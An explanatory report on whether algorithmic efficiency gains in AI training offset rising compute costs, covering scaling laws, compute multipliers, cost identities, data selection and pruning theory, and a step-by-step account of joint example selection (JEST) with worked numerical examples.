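# Algorithmic efficiency gains in AI training and whether they offset rising compute costs

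## Training compute, efficiency and three meanings of "offset"

Algorithmic efficiency in AI training is the performance that a training method delivers for a given amount of computation. It has risen for more than a decade, as researchers found network designs, training procedures and ways of choosing data that reach the same result with less arithmetic. For example, *Data curation via joint example selection further accelerates multimodal learning* (Evans, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called joint example selection (JEST), which matched a strong image-and-text model in up to 13 times fewer training steps. Over the same years, developers spent increasing amounts on the largest training runs. *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that training costs grow 3.5 times a year. Whether the savings offset the spending depends on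 how one counts savings and what "offset" means.

### From a batch of examples to a bill

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable values called parameters, and language models have billions of them. During training, a language model receives text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The loss measures how wrong these predictions are. The usual version, cross-entropy, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens. A loss of 2.3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 10% on the correct token, and a loss of zero would mean the model gave the correct token a probability of 100% every time.

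The training program then computes the gradient, which measures how quickly the loss would rise or fall as each parameter increases, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the loss. Computing the gradient over all the data at every update would take far too much computation, so the program estimates it from a sample of the examples, called a batch. One update from one batch is an iteration. In the standard procedure, uniform sampling, every example has the same chance of entering a batch. Data-selection methods choose examples deliberately instead of at random.

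The unit of work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a run's training compute is the total number of FLOPs it uses. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, gave a simple estimate for the Transformer, the network design behind most current language models. Each token costs about two FLOPs per parameter when the model makes its prediction, and about four more when the program works backwards through the network to get the gradient. So

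C ≈ 6 × N × B × S

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters, B the number of tokens in a batch and S the number of iterations. B × S is simply the number of tokens processed. A model with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion tokens of training text needs about 1.2 × 10²² FLOPs.

The cost of a training run's FLOPs depends on the chip-hours needed to perform them, meaning the number of chips multiplied by the hours they run. For rented chips, the cost is the hourly price times the chip-hours. For chips that the developer owns, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) counts the value the chips lose during the run, at a rate of about 28% a year, since newer chips make older ones worth less. It adds the cost of electricity, calculated by multiplying the chip-hours by the chip's rated power, the share of that power it actually draws,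 an overhead for cooling and power distribution, and the price per kilowatt-hour. The paper estimates that the hardware for OpenAI's GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, but that the training run cost $40 million, including energy, when the purchase is spread over the hardware's useful life. Estimates based on rental prices were about twice as high, on average, as those from the ownership method.

FLOPs per dollar is a run's FLOPs divided by its cost. Published trends often use the peak speed on a chip's specification sheet. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* does this and reports gains of about 49% a year since 2023. Real runs fall short of the peak because chips wait for memory and for one another, so a better-organised run can raise FLOPs per dollar on the same chips.

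### How slowly loss falls

Loss falls so regularly as compute grows that researchers can fit a formula to it, called a scaling law. Kaplan and colleagues found that with plenty of data and a well-chosen model size, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. Under this formula, using ten times the compute cuts the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million (2²⁰) times the compute.

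Later researchers revised how a developer should divide compute between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most of any increase into the model. The DeepMind researchers behind *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) trained more than 400 models and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. Their own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and outperformed the 280-billion-parameter Gopher on the same compute, because it saw four times as much text. Their formula also has a floor below which loss cannot go, however large the run. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found errors in the original fit and estimated it again from data they reconstructed from a published chart:

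L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

Here L is the loss and D the number of training tokens. Their fit favours about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, and with six FLOPs per parameter per token, the formula gives these values:

| Training compute (FLOPs) | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 2.9 billion | 58 billion | 2.31 |
| 10²² | 9.1 billion | 183 billion | 2.14 |
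| 10²³ | 29 billion | 577 billion | 2.03 |
| 10²⁴ | 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1.96 |

A thousandfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 15%, which raises the typical probability the model assigns to the right token from about 10% to about 14%. (The runs at 10²³ and 10²⁴ FLOPs are larger than the runs used for the fit, so their values are extrapolations.) Each tenfold increase removes about a third of the excess loss, the part above the floor of 1.82. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) gives the general rule that if the exponents on parameters and data are ι and κ, the excess loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −ικ/(ι+κ), which here is −0.18.

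Small changes in loss can go with large changes in what a model can do. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that a further tenfold increase in spending may be the difference between undergraduate and PhD-level skill. But loss is only loosely linked to capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes scaling laws as regularities in past data that predict technical measures rather than value to users. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though its technical gains were in line with scaling laws.

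### The compute multiplier

Because the curve is so flat, real improvements look trivial when methods are compared by their loss. Researchers therefore usually compare the compute that each method needs to reach the same loss. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) defines the compute multiplier, or compute-equivalent gain, as a function f(C) such that the new method with C/f(C) FLOPs matches the old method with C FLOPs. If f is 2 at 10²³ FLOPs, the new method needs 5 × 10²². With an exponent of 0.18, a method that cuts the excess loss by only 10% at equal compute has a multiplier of about 1.8.

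The multiplier f can vary with scale because two methods can have curves of different steepness. Suppose the old method's excess loss falls as C^−a and the new one's as C^−b. Setting the two losses equal makes f proportional to C^(1−a/b). When a equals b, the exponent is zero and the gain is the same at every scale. With the illustrative values a = 0.15 and b = 0.20, f grows as C^0.25, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies f by about 1.8. Gundlach and colleagues found a scale-dependent gain when they compared Transformers with LSTMs, an older network design that reads text one token at a time. The Transformer's advantage was 7.9-fold at a lenient loss target and 29-fold at a stricter one. A multiplier is therefore hard to interpret without a stated scale and baseline.

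Effective compute is training compute times the multiplier. A run of 10²⁵ FLOPs with a method three times as efficient as the baseline has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, the amount the baseline method would need to match it. If the multiplier depends on scale, the relevant value is the one at the baseline's 3 × 10²⁵ FLOPs. The idea works less well for distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI points out that distillation lets a developer copy an existing level of capability with little compute, but doesn't by itself let them go past the larger model with the same compute. Most estimates of "algorithmic progress" also include gains from better data, so the name is a little misleading.

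### Iterations, FLOPs, hours and dollars

A method can improve one measure of efficiency and worsen another. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (2021) documents cases in which the ranking of two models reverses when the efficiency measure changes.

Iterations are easy to count, but comparing them can be misleading because one iteration may require much more computation than another. A method that scores many candidate examples before choosing a batch does extra arithmetic at every step. If it needs five times fewer iterations but each takes four times as many FLOPs, it saves only a fifth of the computation. Evans and colleagues therefore report both measures for JEST, with up to 13 times fewer iterations and 10 times less computation.

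Batch size creates the same conflict without any data selection. Larger batches give a more accurate gradient, so training needs fewer iterations, but each one processes more examples. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, derived a trade-off:

(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

S is the number of iterations, E is the number of examples processed, and the minimum values of each are the lowest that can reach the target. At the critical batch size, a run takes twice the minimum of each. A run within 10% of the minimum number of iterations processes 11 times the minimum number of examples, and so uses roughly 11 times the minimum FLOPs. A developer with many chips may still accept some of this extra computation, because the chips can share a large batch and finish sooner.

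FLOP counts leave out the time chips spend fetching data from memory and communicating. Kaddour, Key and colleagues (2023), in *No Train No Gain*, note that they also ignore how well the work divides among processors. An LSTM and a Transformer with equal FLOPs can take very different times to run. Flash Attention, a faster way to compute the Transformer's central operation, saves time and energy without changing the FLOP count. Wall-clock time reflects these differences but varies between machines, and even between runs on one machine. Kaddour and colleagues propose timing an iteration on a fixed reference machine and multiplying by the number of iterations.

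The dollar cost of training depends on prices as well as on the amount of compute. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports a tenfold fall in the FLOPs needed for a given accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Entrants in a public contest cut the cost of reaching the same accuracy from $2,323 to $12.60, or 184-fold. That drop reflects better chips, cheaper cloud rental and fuller use of each chip as well as better algorithms, so it cannot isolate algorithmic progress. Training budgets also have to cover data. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) calculates that data takes 12% of the best budget at prices typical of web text and 86% at prices typical of expert-made examples. In the expert case, even a large saving in FLOPs barely reduces the total cost.

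### What efficiency might offset

In the plainest sense of "offset", efficiency greatly lowers the cost of a fixed result. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, cite an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train to 93% accuracy in 2017 and $5 in 2021. They call this the access effect, because many developers can now afford a result that only a few could before.

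The price of staying at the forefront is the cost of a frontier training run, one of the largest of its time. The capability developers aim for in these runs keeps rising. Efficiency gains also let the same money buy a better model, which Pilz and colleagues call the performance effect. In Amodei's illustration, a twofold efficiency gain lets a developer reach a 40% score on a coding test for $5 million instead of $10 million, or 60% for $50 million instead of $100 million. Amodei expects companies to put the whole saving into the better model.

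Total spending on compute also includes experiments, failed attempts and the computation that serves users. Cottier and colleagues estimate that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as its final training run. The total covers spending by every developer, including those who start training models only because it has become cheap.

One identity connects these questions:

cost of a run = effective compute wanted / (algorithmic efficiency × FLOPs per dollar)

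Algorithmic efficiency here is the compute multiplier relative to a fixed baseline. Dividing a training run's target effective compute by algorithmic efficiency gives the FLOPs the run needs, and dividing those by FLOPs per dollar gives its cost. The yearly growth factor of cost is therefore the growth factor of target effective compute divided by the product of the growth factors of algorithmic efficiency and FLOPs per dollar.

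In a hypothetical example, a developer wants 10²⁶ effective FLOPs in year one. It uses the baseline method (efficiency 1) and gets 10¹⁸ FLOPs per dollar, so the run costs $100 million. By year two, algorithmic efficiency has risen fourfold and FLOPs per dollar 1.25-fold, a combined fivefold gain, so last year's model now costs $20 million to train. But the developer wants ten times the effective compute, so its new frontier run costs $200 million. If five smaller developers each train last year's model as well, total spending is $300 million. The cost of a fixed result has fallen by 80%, while the cost of the frontier run has doubled and total spending has tripled.

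Measured compute trends usually count actual FLOPs, not effective ones. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows 5x a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49x. Dividing the first by the second implies that training costs grow about 3.4x a year, close to Epoch's separate estimate of 3.5x. Dividing again by algorithmic efficiency gains would count them twice, because developers' choice of how many FLOPs to buy already reflects them.

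The identity holds whatever developers do, so it can't show what would have happened without the efficiency gains. In the invented example, the year-two run would have cost $1 billion with year-one methods and chips, but efficiency saved $800 million only if the developer would have paid the full $1 billion. More likely, the amount of effective compute developers want depends on its price. Halving the price raises spending if they then want more than twice as much, and lowers it if they want less than twice as much.

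## Theory: why choosing examples can save computation

Uniform sampling gives each example the same share of the computation, regardless of how much the model can still learn from it. *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable* (Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues, 2022) describes two kinds of examples in web-scraped data that waste computation. Redundant examples mostly belong to over-represented kinds of object, which the model learns early, so further examples of them hardly change its parameters. Noisy examples have wrong or ambiguous labels, such as a caption that doesn't describe its photograph, and training on them does little to improve predictions on new data.

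Choosing examples can save computation only if some are more useful than others. *OptiSelect* (2026) makes this precise for a single update, where the fall in loss depends, to a close approximation, on the average usefulness of the examples in the batch. If all candidates are equally useful, choosing among them is no better than picking at random. If they differ, the training program still has to estimate their usefulness without training on each one, and the estimate has to take less computation than it saves.

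### Sampling by gradient size

Importance sampling draws examples with unequal probabilities and then corrects for the imbalance. Katharopoulos and Fleuret (2018), in *Not All Samples Are Created Equal*, set out the argument for neural networks. Suppose the training set has N examples, and the program draws example i with probability p_i and multiplies its gradient g_i by 1/(N × p_i). The average update is then

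Σ p_i × g_i / (N × p_i) = (1/N) × Σ g_i

which is the ordinary average gradient, whatever the probabilities. (An example that comes up twice as often as under uniform sampling counts half as much each time.) The probabilities change only how widely individual updates scatter around that average. Scatter slows training, because the expected progress of a step equals the progress of a noiseless step minus a penalty proportional to the variance. The variance is lowest when p_i is proportional to the size of g_i.

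If 90 of 100 examples have a gradient of size 1 and the other 10 have a gradient of size 10, the average squared size of a gradient drawn by uniform sampling is 10.9. Sampling in proportion to gradient size, then reweighting to correct for the uneven probabilities, gives every gradient a size of 1.9 and a squared size of 3.6. A batch chosen this way is about as accurate as a uniform batch three times as large.

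Finding the exact gradient of every candidate would cost as much as training on all of them. Katharopoulos and Fleuret use an upper bound on gradient size instead, which the program can calculate from the forward pass, the stage at which the model makes its predictions. Their method draws B candidates uniformly, scores them, and then draws a smaller batch of b from the candidates. Since the backward pass, which produces the gradient, takes about twice as long, they guarantee a speed-up when

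B + 3b < 3τb

where τ is how many times larger a uniform batch would have to be for the same accuracy. With five candidates for every place in the batch, τ has to exceed 2.7. The example above, at about 3.0, saves 12%. With ten candidates per place the threshold is 4.3, and the same data make training slower.

Early in training all gradients have roughly the same size, so τ is close to 1 and the method falls back on uniform sampling. Poor estimates can also produce weights that make updates noisier than uniform sampling would. *Exploring Variance Reduction in Importance Sampling for Efficient DNN Training* (2025) gives a test for detecting such cases.

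The savings from importance sampling are also limited. Like a larger batch, it reduces noise in the gradient, but the trade-off that McCandlish and colleagues derived sets a minimum number of iterations even when there is no noise. Larger savings require a method that changes what the model learns from, and so drops the correction that keeps the average update the same.

### The learnability score

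Mindermann and colleagues began from a different goal, which was to pick the example that most reduces the loss on a holdout set, a sample of data outside the training set that resembles what the model will later face. Training on each candidate in turn and measuring the holdout loss would be far too expensive, but Bayes' rule gives the answer indirectly. Write D for the data the model has trained on so far, H for the holdout set, and (x, y) for a candidate input and its label. Then

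log p(H | D, x, y) = log p(H | D) + log p(y | x, D, H) − log p(y | x, D)

The derivation assumes that an input without its label carries no information about other labels. The term log p(H | D) is the same for every candidate, so it can't affect the choice. Since the loss is the negative logarithm of a probability, what remains is

score = loss on (x, y) after training on D − loss on (x, y) after training on D and H

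In other words, a candidate helps to predict the holdout set exactly as much as the holdout set helps to predict the candidate's label.

The exact score is still impractical because it requires updating both models after every choice. Mindermann and colleagues made three approximations. They used ordinary trained networks in place of ideal Bayesian ones. They trained the reference model on the holdout set alone and never updated it, so its losses need calculating only once. They also made it much smaller than the learner, the model in training. On a set of handwritten digits, the ranking from a close but computationally demanding version of the score had a correlation of 0.75 with the ranking after the first approximation, and 0.51 after all three. Bayes' rule therefore justifies only the exact score, and support for the practical version comes from experiments.

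The practical version is the learnability score, which is the learner's loss minus the reference model's loss. Each loss can also be used alone to select examples, and Evans and colleagues compare all three rules. The hard-learner rule picks examples with a high loss under the learner, and the easy-reference rule picks those with a low loss under the reference model. The table applies the three rules to three examples for an image classifier, with invented losses. The redundant example is another clear photograph of a dog, the noisy one is a beach labelled "toaster", and the useful one is a correctly labelled heron that the learner still gets wrong.

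| Example | Learner's loss (hard-learner score) | Reference model's loss | Easy-reference score | Learnability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.1 |
| Noisy | 5.0 | 4.8 | −4.8 | 0.2 |
| Useful | 3.0 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 2.2 |

The hard-learner rule ranks the beach first, since nothing in the picture suggests a toaster. Evans and colleagues note that this rule works on small, clean datasets but tends to do harm on large, messy ones. The easy-reference rule ranks the dog first and would keep doing so throughout training, because its scores don't depend on what the learner has already learned. Only the learnability score ranks the heron first.

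However, the score can't distinguish a mislabelled example from a correctly labelled one that the reference data doesn't cover. Suppose a photograph of a rare orchid has the right label, but the reference model never trained on orchids. The reference model's loss might be 4.4 and the learner's 4.5, which gives a score of 0.1, below that of the mislabelled beach. Mindermann and colleagues regard skipping such outliers as mostly desirable, since they rarely come up in use, but warn that selection could neglect data about minority groups. The choice of reference data therefore affects which examples the learner trains on. Scoring examples one at a time also lets near-duplicates into the same batch, which JEST avoids by scoring batches as a whole.

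### Pruning and the power law

The scores above apply during training, whereas pruning discards examples beforehand. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) make the strongest theoretical claim for pruning in *Beyond neural scaling laws*. If error falls as a power of dataset size, each additional random example reduces error less than the one before, and cutting error from 3% to 2% can take ten times as much data. Sorscher and colleagues asked whether careful pruning could make error fall exponentially with dataset size instead.

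The analysis uses the perceptron, a simple classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. A "teacher" perceptron labels a pool of random points, and a "student" learns from them. Points near the teacher's boundary are hard and points far from it are easy. If the student trains on all the points, its error is inversely proportional to the number of examples per parameter. If it trains only on the hardest points, and these make up a fixed fraction of the pool, its error falls exponentially at first and then returns to the inverse relationship. The exponential fall continues only if the fraction kept shrinks as the pool grows. Each point kept then still provides a useful amount of information about the boundary, whereas the information from each additional random point falls towards zero.

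The result depends on a plentiful pool and an accurate ranking. When data are scarce, it is better to keep the easy examples, because the student needs a rough idea of the boundary before it can refine it. In practice, the model that ranks the examples is imperfect. If its boundary is tilted 10 degrees from the true one, Sorscher and colleagues calculate that keeping less than 24% of a large pool brings no further gain. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46%. The exponential law is also stated in terms of the examples kept, but the pool has to grow faster than the training set, and every example in it has to be scored.

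Their experiments on three standard image collections did show error falling faster than a power law. But most of the ranking methods they compared on ImageNet did poorly, and the best had to keep about 80% of the images to match full training. ImageNet may be a hard case, because its makers had already filtered out many uninformative pictures. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) is more pessimistic, arguing that pruning by score generally fails when it keeps 30% of the data or less, which is where the large gains ought to appear.

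More recent theory also covers label quality. Dohmatob, Pezeshki and Askari-Hemmat (2025), in *Why Less is More (Sometimes)*, derived exact error curves for linear classifiers. With abundant data and an accurate ranking, the hardest examples are best if the labels are right, and the easiest are best if the labels come from an unreliable source, such as a weak model. They also compared keeping the hardest examples with discarding at random, for small and large datasets with good and poor labels, and found that using all the data was best except when data was abundant and labels were good. *Asymptotic Theory of Iterated Empirical Risk Minimization, with Applications to Active Learning* (2026) describes another remedy for bad labels, which is to train on all the data, drop the examples that the resulting model misclassifies, and train again.

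*Hard Way, The Only Way* (Dohmatob, 2026) goes further by identifying the best possible pruning rule for a linear classifier with N input dimensions and a much larger number P of examples. When the classifier is trained on all P examples with a squared-error loss, its error falls as 1/√P. When it is trained on only the 2N hardest examples, its error falls as 1/P, and no pruning rule does better. With 1,000 dimensions and a million examples, the best training set has 2,000 examples. A pool a hundred times larger would cut the error tenfold without pruning and a hundredfold with it, and the pruned training set would still have 2,000 examples.

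This saving assumes a perfect ranking. When data are scarce and the ranking is inaccurate, Dohmatob finds that keeping every example works best. The slow 1/√P rate is also typical of loss functions without an exponential tail. Cross-entropy has an exponential tail, so the speed-up may not carry over to language models.

### When the good data run out

Most pruning theory leaves out the training budget. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, put it at the centre. The best data are limited, so a long run on them has to repeat them, and each repetition teaches less. They modelled error as y = a × n^b + d, where n is the number of examples seen, d is an error that no amount of data removes, and b is a negative number that measures the usefulness of the data. After k repetitions, b shrinks to

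b × (1/2)^(k/τ)

where τ now stands for the half-life, the number of repetitions that halves the usefulness.

They sorted 128 million image-and-caption pairs by quality and fitted these numbers to each band. The best tenth of the data started at b = −0.18, and the band between the top 30% and the top 40% started at −0.10. With an invented half-life of five repetitions, five repeats would halve the best band's value to −0.09, making fresh data from the worse band slightly more useful. In the fitted curves, this switch came after about four passes.

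The best filter therefore depends on the length of the run. For ImageNet accuracy, Goyal and colleagues predicted that keeping the top 10% of examples is best for runs of up to 100 million examples, the top 20% for runs of up to 350 million, and the top 30% for longer runs. A popular filter that keeps about a tenth of the pool improved average accuracy by 7.5% at 128 million examples, but did worse than no filtering beyond 450 million, when the model had seen each filtered example about 35 times. They used one pool and one batch size, and didn't establish that the fitted numbers hold for a pool a hundred times larger.

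Language models usually go through their data only a few times, so repetition may matter less for them. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) nevertheless found a similar pattern in runs that used each document once. The best share of the data to keep rose from 3% at 10²⁰ FLOPs to 30% at 10²³, which suggests that larger models get more out of mediocre text. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found no clear trend with compute and suggests that extrapolation probably explains the disagreement. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) found that up to ten passes over a heavily filtered set can beat one pass over a set ten times larger, if the training recipe is adjusted.

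Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, studied the opposite extreme, where data is scarce and compute is nearly unlimited. In their experiments, models trained on unfiltered web text eventually outperformed those trained on filtered text as compute grew. They predict that for a pool of 240 trillion tokens this could happen from about 10³⁰ FLOPs, roughly 700 times what a trillion-parameter model needs for a single pass over that pool. If so, filtering should keep helping for a long time, though by less and less.

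### The break-even rule

Whether selection saves computation comes down to one division:

net saving = reduction in iterations / relative cost per iteration

The reduction in iterations is the number needed under uniform sampling divided by the number needed with selection. The same ratio can be calculated for the FLOPs of one iteration. Selection uses more computation than uniform sampling if the product of the two ratios is below 1.

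Theory does predict how much computation selection adds. Suppose the program scores k candidates for every one it keeps, and the learner and reference model are the same size. A forward pass takes a third of a training step's FLOPs, and the learner's pass on the chosen examples counts towards training. For each example kept, selection therefore adds (k − 1)/3 of a training step's FLOPs for the learner and k/3 for the reference model.

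| Share discarded | Candidates per chosen example | Relative cost per iteration | With stored reference losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 80% | 5 | 4.0 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 10 | 7.3 | 4.0 |

The 80% row agrees with the compute figures that Evans and colleagues report for JEST. At that setting, a method has to cut iterations more than fourfold to save compute, or more than 2.3-fold if the reference losses are already on disk. Storing the losses helps only when several runs, or several passes over the data, reuse them. Training the reference model also takes compute. If it takes 5% of the FLOPs of the uniform run, a method that cuts iterations fivefold but uses 2.3 times the compute per iteration reduces total FLOPs by a factor of 1.9 rather than 2.1.

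Scoring examples with a small model or low-resolution images takes less computation but ranks them less accurately. In *Bad Students Make Great Teachers*, Evans, Pathak and colleagues (2023) scored examples with small models and needed 46% fewer updates on one task and 51% fewer on another, but saved at most 25% of the computation. Including scoring, each update must therefore have used at least 1.4 times as much computation as an update on uniformly sampled examples. A developer in a hurry may accept using more FLOPs overall, because extra machines can score examples in parallel and the run finishes sooner.

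Examples differ in how much computation they require as well as in how useful they are. *Cost-Aware Learning* (Mohri, Globerson and colleagues, 2026) shows that training reaches a given error with the least computation when it samples each example in proportion to the size of its gradient divided by the square root of the computation it requires. A text four times as long therefore needs a gradient twice as large to be sampled with the same probability. In the paper's simulation, sampling by gradient size alone took the fewest iterations, but the paper's rule used the least computation.

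### What theory cannot settle

Counting operations gives the computation side of the rule, but nobody can yet calculate the reduction in iterations in advance. That reduction depends on how much the candidates differ and how well the scores rank them, and both change as the model learns. The exact results cover linear models on idealised data, and Dohmatob and colleagues list non-linear models as future work. Finding a small subset that would train a good model is also a separate problem from showing that one exists. *Towards Faithful Data Selection* (2026) asks whether any algorithm can find one from a finite training set and a validation set of moderate size.

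Theory also leaves open whether the gains grow or shrink with scale. Sorscher and colleagues find that a larger pool of data lets developers discard a larger share of it and save more compute. Goyal and colleagues find that developers with a larger compute budget and the same pool should filter less strictly. These results are compatible because both depend on how much data a developer has relative to the compute it will use. If compute grows fivefold in a year and developers keep to the Chinchilla proportions, they need about 2.2 times as many tokens. If the supply of data grows more slowly, they can discard a smaller share each year, and selection contributes less to efficiency, first at the frontier.

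## How joint example selection works

The selection rules described so far score examples one at a time, which makes sense when an example's loss depends only on the example itself. Joint example selection (JEST) speeds up image-and-text training, where the loss on a captioned photograph also depends on the other examples in its batch, so it can be low in one batch and high in another. Evans and colleagues therefore score whole batches.

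### A loss that depends on the batch

Contrastive training teaches a model to match images with their captions. An image encoder network turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a text encoder turns each caption into an embedding with as many numbers (768 in the main JEST model). The similarity of an image and a caption is the dot product of their embeddings, both scaled to length 1, so it ranges from −1 to 1. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), which introduced the CLIP model, set the standard task of predicting which of the N × N possible pairings of N images and their N captions actually occurred.

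CLIP's loss, the softmax loss, treats this as multiple choice, with all the captions in the batch as candidate answers for each image and all the images as candidates for each caption. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, replaced it with a separate yes-or-no question for every combination of an image and a caption. JEST uses this sigmoid loss by default. For image i and caption j with similarity s_ij, the model computes

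u_ij = α × s_ij + β

and estimates the probability of a match as 1/(1 + exp(−u_ij)). The numbers α and β are parameters that the model learns along with the rest. The loss of pair i is

loss_i = log(1 + exp(−u_ii)) + Σ_{j≠i} log(1 + exp(u_ij))

The first term is small when the image fits its own caption. The sum runs over every other caption in the batch and is small when the image fits none of them.

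In a batch of 32,768 pairs, the size JEST uses, each image has one right caption and 32,767 wrong ones. An untrained model has similarities near zero, so without β each image-caption combination would have a loss of log 2, or 0.69, and the losses from the wrong captions would total about 22,700 per image. Zhai and colleagues start β at −10 (and α at 10) to prevent the very large first updates this would cause. The wrong captions then add about 1.5 in total to each image's loss, and the right one adds about 10.

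The sum also depends on the rest of the batch. Suppose a batch contains a photograph of a heron among tractors and birthday cakes. Even a half-trained model gives "a red tractor" a low probability of matching the heron, so those terms are close to zero and the model learns almost nothing from them. If the batch also contains a photograph captioned "a white stork", the sum gains a term that the model may get badly wrong, and correcting it requires learning how the two birds differ. Researchers call examples like this hard negatives and have long collected them on purpose.

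Some hard negatives are labelling mistakes. Zhai and colleagues point out that the loss treats each caption as matching only its own image, which is often untrue of web data. For example, two photographs of the Eiffel Tower may each fit the other's caption, but the loss counts both swapped pairs as wrong. The learnability score handles this case well if the reference model is good, because both models then have a high loss on the mislabelled pairs and the difference between their losses is small.

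### Building the batch

JEST applies the learnability score to every combination of an image and a caption. The score S_ij is the learner's loss on image i with caption j, minus the reference model's loss on the same combination. These scores form a square matrix with matching pairs on the diagonal and mismatches elsewhere. For 32,768 pairs, the matrix has about 1.07 billion cells, of which 32,768 are on the diagonal. A batch's score is the sum of all the cells whose row and column both belong to the batch, divided by the batch size. Evans and colleagues plotted the matrix and found much of its structure off the diagonal, where scoring pairs one by one can't detect it.

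Comparing every possible batch is out of the question, so the method builds one in stages:

1. The program draws a "super-batch" of B pairs at random. To discard 80% and keep b = 32,768, it draws 163,840.
2. The learner and the reference model each produce embeddings for all B pairs. The program turns them into two loss matrices and subtracts one from the other to get S.
3. It samples a first chunk of 2,048 pairs, using only the diagonal. A pair's probability is proportional to exp(S_ii).
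4. It rescores every remaining pair k as S_kk + Σ (S_ik + S_ki), where i runs over the pairs already chosen.
5. It samples another 2,048 pairs using the new scores, then rescores and samples again until 16 chunks fill the batch.
6. The learner trains on the batch in the ordinary way, and the program draws the next super-batch.

The rescoring step counts combinations in both directions between a candidate pair and the pairs already chosen, because a new pair adds both an image and a caption. Its caption becomes a wrong answer for every chosen image, and every chosen caption becomes a wrong answer for its image. By the sixteenth chunk, a candidate's score contains 61,440 of these cross terms and one term for its own image and caption.

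Joint example selection samples candidates in proportion to the exponential of their scores, so lower-scoring candidates can still be picked. In their pseudocode for the full training step, Evans and colleagues make this less likely by multiplying all scores by 100 first. A candidate that scores 0.02 higher than another is then about 7.4 times as likely to be picked on a given draw.

Pairs within one chunk don't affect one another's scores. This loses little, because only about 6% of the cross-combinations in a finished batch fall inside a single chunk. Evans and colleagues found that 16 chunks were enough to match the learnability reached by Gibbs sampling, a slower procedure that revises the batch over thousands of iterations. JEST also drops the correction that importance sampling applies to keep the average update unchanged. When the researchers tried reweighting the selected examples,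 performance got worse.

### Four pairs, choose two

A small invented example shows how joint and independent selection can give different results. Each row is an image, each column is a caption, and each cell is the learnability of that pair.

| Image | "heron" | "stork" | "tractor" | "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Stork | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Tractor | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
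| Dog | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The 0.9 in the first row could be the rounded difference between a loss of 1.31 for the learner and 0.40 for the reference model. The learner's u for the heron photograph and the word "stork" would be 1.0, a wrong answer, and the reference model's would be −0.7.

The tractor pair (1.4) and the heron pair (1.2) have the highest diagonal scores. Their cross terms are zero, so as a batch they score 2.6. The heron and stork pairs have a lower combined diagonal score, but with their cross terms they total 1.2 + 1.0 + 0.9 + 0.8 = 3.9, the highest of the six possible batches.

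This example selects two chunks of one pair each and leaves out the multiplication by 100. The first draw uses the diagonal, which gives the tractor a 36% chance, the heron 29%, the stork 24% and the dog 11%. If the heron is drawn first, the stork's score rises from 1.0 to 2.7 while the tractor's stays at 1.4, and the stork has a 73% chance of being drawn next. JEST picks the heron and the stork together, in either order, 40% of the time, compared with 19% when both draws use the diagonal.

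Sampling whole batches exactly in proportion to the exponential of their totals would pick the two birds 57% of the time. The staged procedure picks them less often because it makes the first draw without considering possible partners. If it draws the tractor first, it can no longer select the best batch, and always taking the top score would lead to that mistake every time. In real runs, the first chunk is only a sixteenth of the batch, so a poor early choice has less effect.

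### What one iteration costs

Let F be the FLOPs the learner needs for one forward pass on one pair, so that training on a uniformly sampled pair costs 3F (F forward and 2F backward). JEST runs the learner forward on all B candidates, which is B/b forward passes for each pair it keeps. The kept pairs then need only their backward pass. The cost per kept pair is therefore

F × B/b + 2F = F(2 + B/b)

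When the method discards 80% of examples, B/b is 5. If the reference model's outputs are already stored, the method uses 7F of compute, 2.33 times as much as uniform sampling. If they aren't, running a reference model of the same size adds 5F, for a total of 12F, or 4 times as much as uniform sampling.

The 2.33 figure assumes that the forward pass is reused. This requires the chips to hold its intermediate results in memory for every candidate until the program has made its choice, or at least for those it will keep. The paper's pseudocode instead runs the chosen pairs through the learner a second time, which would raise the total compute to 8F, or 2.67 times.

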